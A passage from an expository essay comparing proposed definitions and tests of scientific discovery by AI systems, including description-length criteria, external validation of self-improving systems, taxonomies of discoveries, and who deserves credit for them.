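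They also wrote every candidate themselves, including the right one, so the benchmark tests whether a program can recognise a necessary extension. They leave inventing one to future work. A ranking also always puts one candidate first, even if all of them are wrong, whereas the system in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* can reject every candidate.

General relativity is not in the benchmark, but it would probably count as an extension because it reproduces Newton's law when gravity is weak and speeds are low. The constraint penalty would be especially useful here because Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with a universal speed limit, and this conflict was visible before much data favored a new theory. The Erdős disproof involves no measurements or changing conditions, so the method cannot classify it.

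The method and the MIT definition can give different results in physics as well. The relativistic rule for adding velocities is an arithmetic formula in u and v with one constant. If the old grammar allows division, finding the rule counts as search under the MIT definition, but Olivieri and Hernández treat it as an extension. They treat temperature-dependent resistance as only a deformation of Ohm's law, but it would count as discovery under the MIT definition if the old schema had no place for temperature.

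Some new theories also withdraw an old constraint, which *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) lists as one of three ways to revise a theory's basic framework. In Newtonian physics, every clock measures the same time between two events, but in general relativity that time also depends on the path the clock takes. Wang and Buehler's schema map must send each old record of a duration to a duration along some path, and the old record may not include the path. Their framework can represent the change, but someone may have to supply paths that nobody thought worth recording under the old theory.

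### One code for every new idea

*A General Theory of Scientific Discovery for AI* (2026) starts earlier in the process, before anyone has chosen variables. A system receives only raw observations and the conditions under which it made them. A theory is any program that predicts future observations, and the system keeps an object, a variable or a law only if it shortens the total code:

J = N · L + (ln 2) · DL(T | B₀)

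L is the average prediction loss on held-out data, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). N is the number of future observations included. DL(T | B₀) is the number of bits needed to state theory T for someone who already has B₀, a library of existing science. The factor ln 2 converts those bits to nats.

If a new concept takes 60 bits (41.6 nats) to state and reduces the average loss from 1.00 to 0.95 nats per observation, it saves 50 nats over 1,000 observations, which makes the total description 8.4 nats shorter. Over 500 observations it saves only 25 nats, so adding it makes the total 16.6 nats longer. The proposal requires researchers to fix the number of observations, N, and the mix of prediction tasks beforehand, because they could otherwise adjust either one to favor a particular theory.

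The held-out data make this a stricter test than the protein system's gate. The single code also removes any sharp boundary between discovery and search, because a new parameter and a new kind of object are both measured by the length of code they require, and may differ only in that length.

The length of a new theory depends on the library, B₀. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. If B₀ includes that geometry, general relativity is a fairly short addition to existing science. If it doesn't, the addition is much longer. The choice of library therefore has the same effect here as the choice of schema in the MIT framework.

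The Erdős disproof scores poorly under this account. The result already follows from the axioms of mathematics, so if the library contains those axioms, the disproof need not shorten the code. The formula penalizes the length of a theory and its errors, but not the work of deriving its consequences. A claim such as "the conjecture is false" could be scored as a prediction, but it would be only one of N events.

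The proposal is a blueprint, with no experiment to weigh against these difficulties. Its selections still depend on which candidate programs someone supplies.

### Tests from outside the system

A shorter code or a better fit can mislead if the system that improves the score also determines how to measure it. *Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is the use of a system's own results to improve how it works. *RSI for Science*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, would credit a scientific system with it only if outside tests govern each cycle. The improvement can be in the system's hypotheses, tools, tests, memory or plan of research. Researchers must also

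- use external tests that could show the system to be wrong;
- keep a record of each cycle;
- report how stable the improvement was along the way;
- account for what the tests cost.

The stability measures come from finance. *Maximum drawdown* is the largest fall from an earlier peak. If a system scores 60, 72, 55 and 75 on the same test over four cycles, it ends with its best result but has a maximum drawdown of 17 points, from 72 to 55. A laboratory that relied on the third version would have been worse off than with the first.

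The protein run meets part of this standard because it has a record of proposals and a fixed gate. But it lacks a test of the final law, and *Auditing Discovery Claims* points out that Wang and Buehler report no control for the amount of computing.

That audit also shows how much an outside test can change a result. It examines RNA design, in which a program looks for a sequence that folds into a required shape. A folded RNA strand has pairs of linked positions, and two pairs cross if, for example, one joins positions 1 and 10 and the other joins 5 and 15. An older folding program writes its predictions with a single kind of bracket, which can represent nested pairs but not crossing ones. So it could not have certified a design with crossing pairs, however long the search ran.

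A new design procedure then solved 43 of 60 crossing targets, according to the folding predictor it had used during design. Only 1 of the 60 counted as solved when three predictors had to agree. On the same 43 targets, a predictor that the procedure had never used confirmed 2 of its designs and 26 of a standard solver's. The apparent new capability therefore depended mostly on one predictor, and no statistic computed from the system and that predictor could have revealed this. The three predictors share some of their physics, so even their agreement is weaker evidence than a laboratory test.

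General relativity is well suited to outside tests. Astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 solar eclipse, and the result could have contradicted Einstein's prediction. *RSI for Science* would credit a change of hypothesis for surviving such a test, whether or not it introduced new vocabulary.

*RSI for Science* is about fields where tests are noisy, slow and expensive. Mathematics is different, since checking a formal proof is none of these. The Erdős disproof could pass the strictest possible gate and still not count as self-improvement, because proving one theorem does not necessarily make a system better at proving the next.

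### Does the MIT definition leave out too much?

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics by what they add. Category A is a new solution or capability, such as a device or an accurate prediction. Category B is a new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws. Category C is a new mathematical framework or guiding principle, such as general relativity. In July 2026 they found AI results in the first two categories but none in the third.

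They attribute the gap to how systems choose ideas, since a large enough search produces plenty of new ones. Einstein began with principles of symmetry, built a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for evidence. To test for this ability, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on material from before 1911 and seeing whether it develops something like general relativity. A project called Machina Mirabilis has tried a version of the test. A model trained this way would also allow a fairer measurement of general relativity's Bayesian surprise.

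The three categories do not correspond to search and discovery. Robert Laughlin's explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which concerns electrons in a strong magnetic field, is in Category A because he found a particular solution within quantum mechanics. But he also introduced excitations that carry a fraction of an electron's charge, which would need a new type in a schema. The Erdős disproof also seems closest to Category A. Shalyt and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can be creative, so a result in a low category can still be imaginative.

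*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divides contributions more finely. It classifies 1,547 prize-winning contributions from 1731 to 2026 by whether they changed the known facts, the available instruments or the description in use. Changes of description made up 45 per cent of the total, and 65 per cent in a subset focused on physics. The paper arranges work on descriptions in six levels:

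| Level | What it does |
|---|---|
| Regression | Solves a problem within the existing description |
| Reinterpretation | Makes the same predictions with less structure |
| Retyping | Changes the level or quantity used in the description |
| Transfer | Brings in the language of another field |
| New object | Adds a kind of thing the language lacked |
| New move | Changes what counts as a move |

On this scale, the Erdős disproof looks like a transfer, because it combined techniques from two fields. General relativity is at least a transfer, because it brought Riemann's geometry into the theory of gravity. It is probably also a new object.

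These figures support the complaint that the MIT definition is too narrow. If prize committees are a reasonable guide, a great deal of important science does not change the description. Some of the other 55 per cent would still count as discovery in the MIT sense, however, because a new instrument usually brings a new operation, which changes the regime. The definition would mainly exclude new facts of a familiar kind.

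The complaint is stronger in mathematics. In a formal system, a definition is an abbreviation that can always be replaced with the longer expression it stands for. If discovery requires an idea that the old language could not express, then every proof in standard set theory is search, however many concepts its author introduces. But if any definition is enough, naming a helper function turns a routine proof into a discovery. A better rule might count a definition only if it also shortens other proofs, similar to DreamCoder's test for library functions, but the MIT definition includes no such rule.

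The Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem, is a still clearer case. It states that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is a nonzero constant. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample. To check a counterexample, you calculate the determinant and find two points that the map sends to the same place. The result settles a major question with one more polynomial map, a type of object that mathematicians have used for centuries.

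Wang and Buehler could reasonably reply that their definition identifies a kind of move and does not rank results by importance. A discovery might be as small as a laboratory adding a table to its database for a minor quantity, while a search might solve a problem that had gone unsolved for decades. Shalyt and colleagues make a similar allowance for the Schwarzschild metric, a solution of Einstein's equations that revealed black holes. It is close to Category A because it is a particular solution, but it changed how physicists understood the whole theory.

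The reply is sound, but if the definition implies no ranking, a system that makes "discoveries" in Wang and Buehler's sense is not necessarily doing better science than one that searches. Their choice of word suggests that it is, since "discovery" is usually praise, and so does their argument that the most important steps in science often change the vocabulary, which they use to motivate their work. "Verified change of vocabulary" would describe the same move without implying that it is better science.

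Even as a description of kinds of move, the definition leaves out changes to the research problem. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) treats the problem as something that evidence can revise, along with the representation and the explanations. An MIT regime does not include the problem, so a system could switch to a much better one while keeping its types, operations and gate, and this would not count as a change of regime.

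### Who makes the discovery?

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that AI excels at exploring the "adjacent possible", Stuart Kauffman's term for possibilities latent in what exists, while the best human scientists create new spaces of possibility. These scientists also decide which possibilities matter and take responsibility for the results. This division resembles the MIT distinction between search and discovery, but Wang and Buehler want software to do both.

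Jimenez and colleagues offer no test for when an AI system has moved from search to discovery. Their prototype, Denario, identified hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of unphysical behavior. They present this as a search through candidate models, but the symmetries could equally count as a new type in some schema.

Fable's Jacobian counterexample was hard to understand at first, and later work recast and generalised it in geometric terms that people could follow. If those terms were new, then under the MIT definition Fable did the search and the people who explained its result made the discovery, though few mathematicians would divide the credit that way.

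Companies often use "discovery" in its ordinary sense of finding something nobody had noticed. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), the Japanese edition of an article by James O'Donnell, covers a case that Anthropic announced on 23 September. A system of 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours working on DNA sequences and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described the pattern before, called it its AI laboratory's first discovery, and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

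Some biologists objected, including one who wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Critics also pointed to earlier research. O'Donnell reports a broader objection to presenting AI as a discoverer in its own right. On this view, new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools, and AI deserves no more credit than a microscope does for what a biologist sees through it.

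Under the MIT definition, finding a new pattern in known sequences counts as search if the schema already has a type for such patterns, no matter who finds it. By the standard of *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, the sequences may be enough to support a claim that the pattern exists, but a claim about its use would need experiments on what the enzyme does. Neither account settles whether the agents or the people who built and directed them deserve the credit.

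It is often hard to credit a discovery to a single contributor. For example, the researchers who developed the network model, Buehler and GPT-5.5 all contributed to the protein law. The MIT group's provenance records could make such contributions easier to separate if they listed the people who chose the question, the types and the gate, as well as the agent that produced each artifact.
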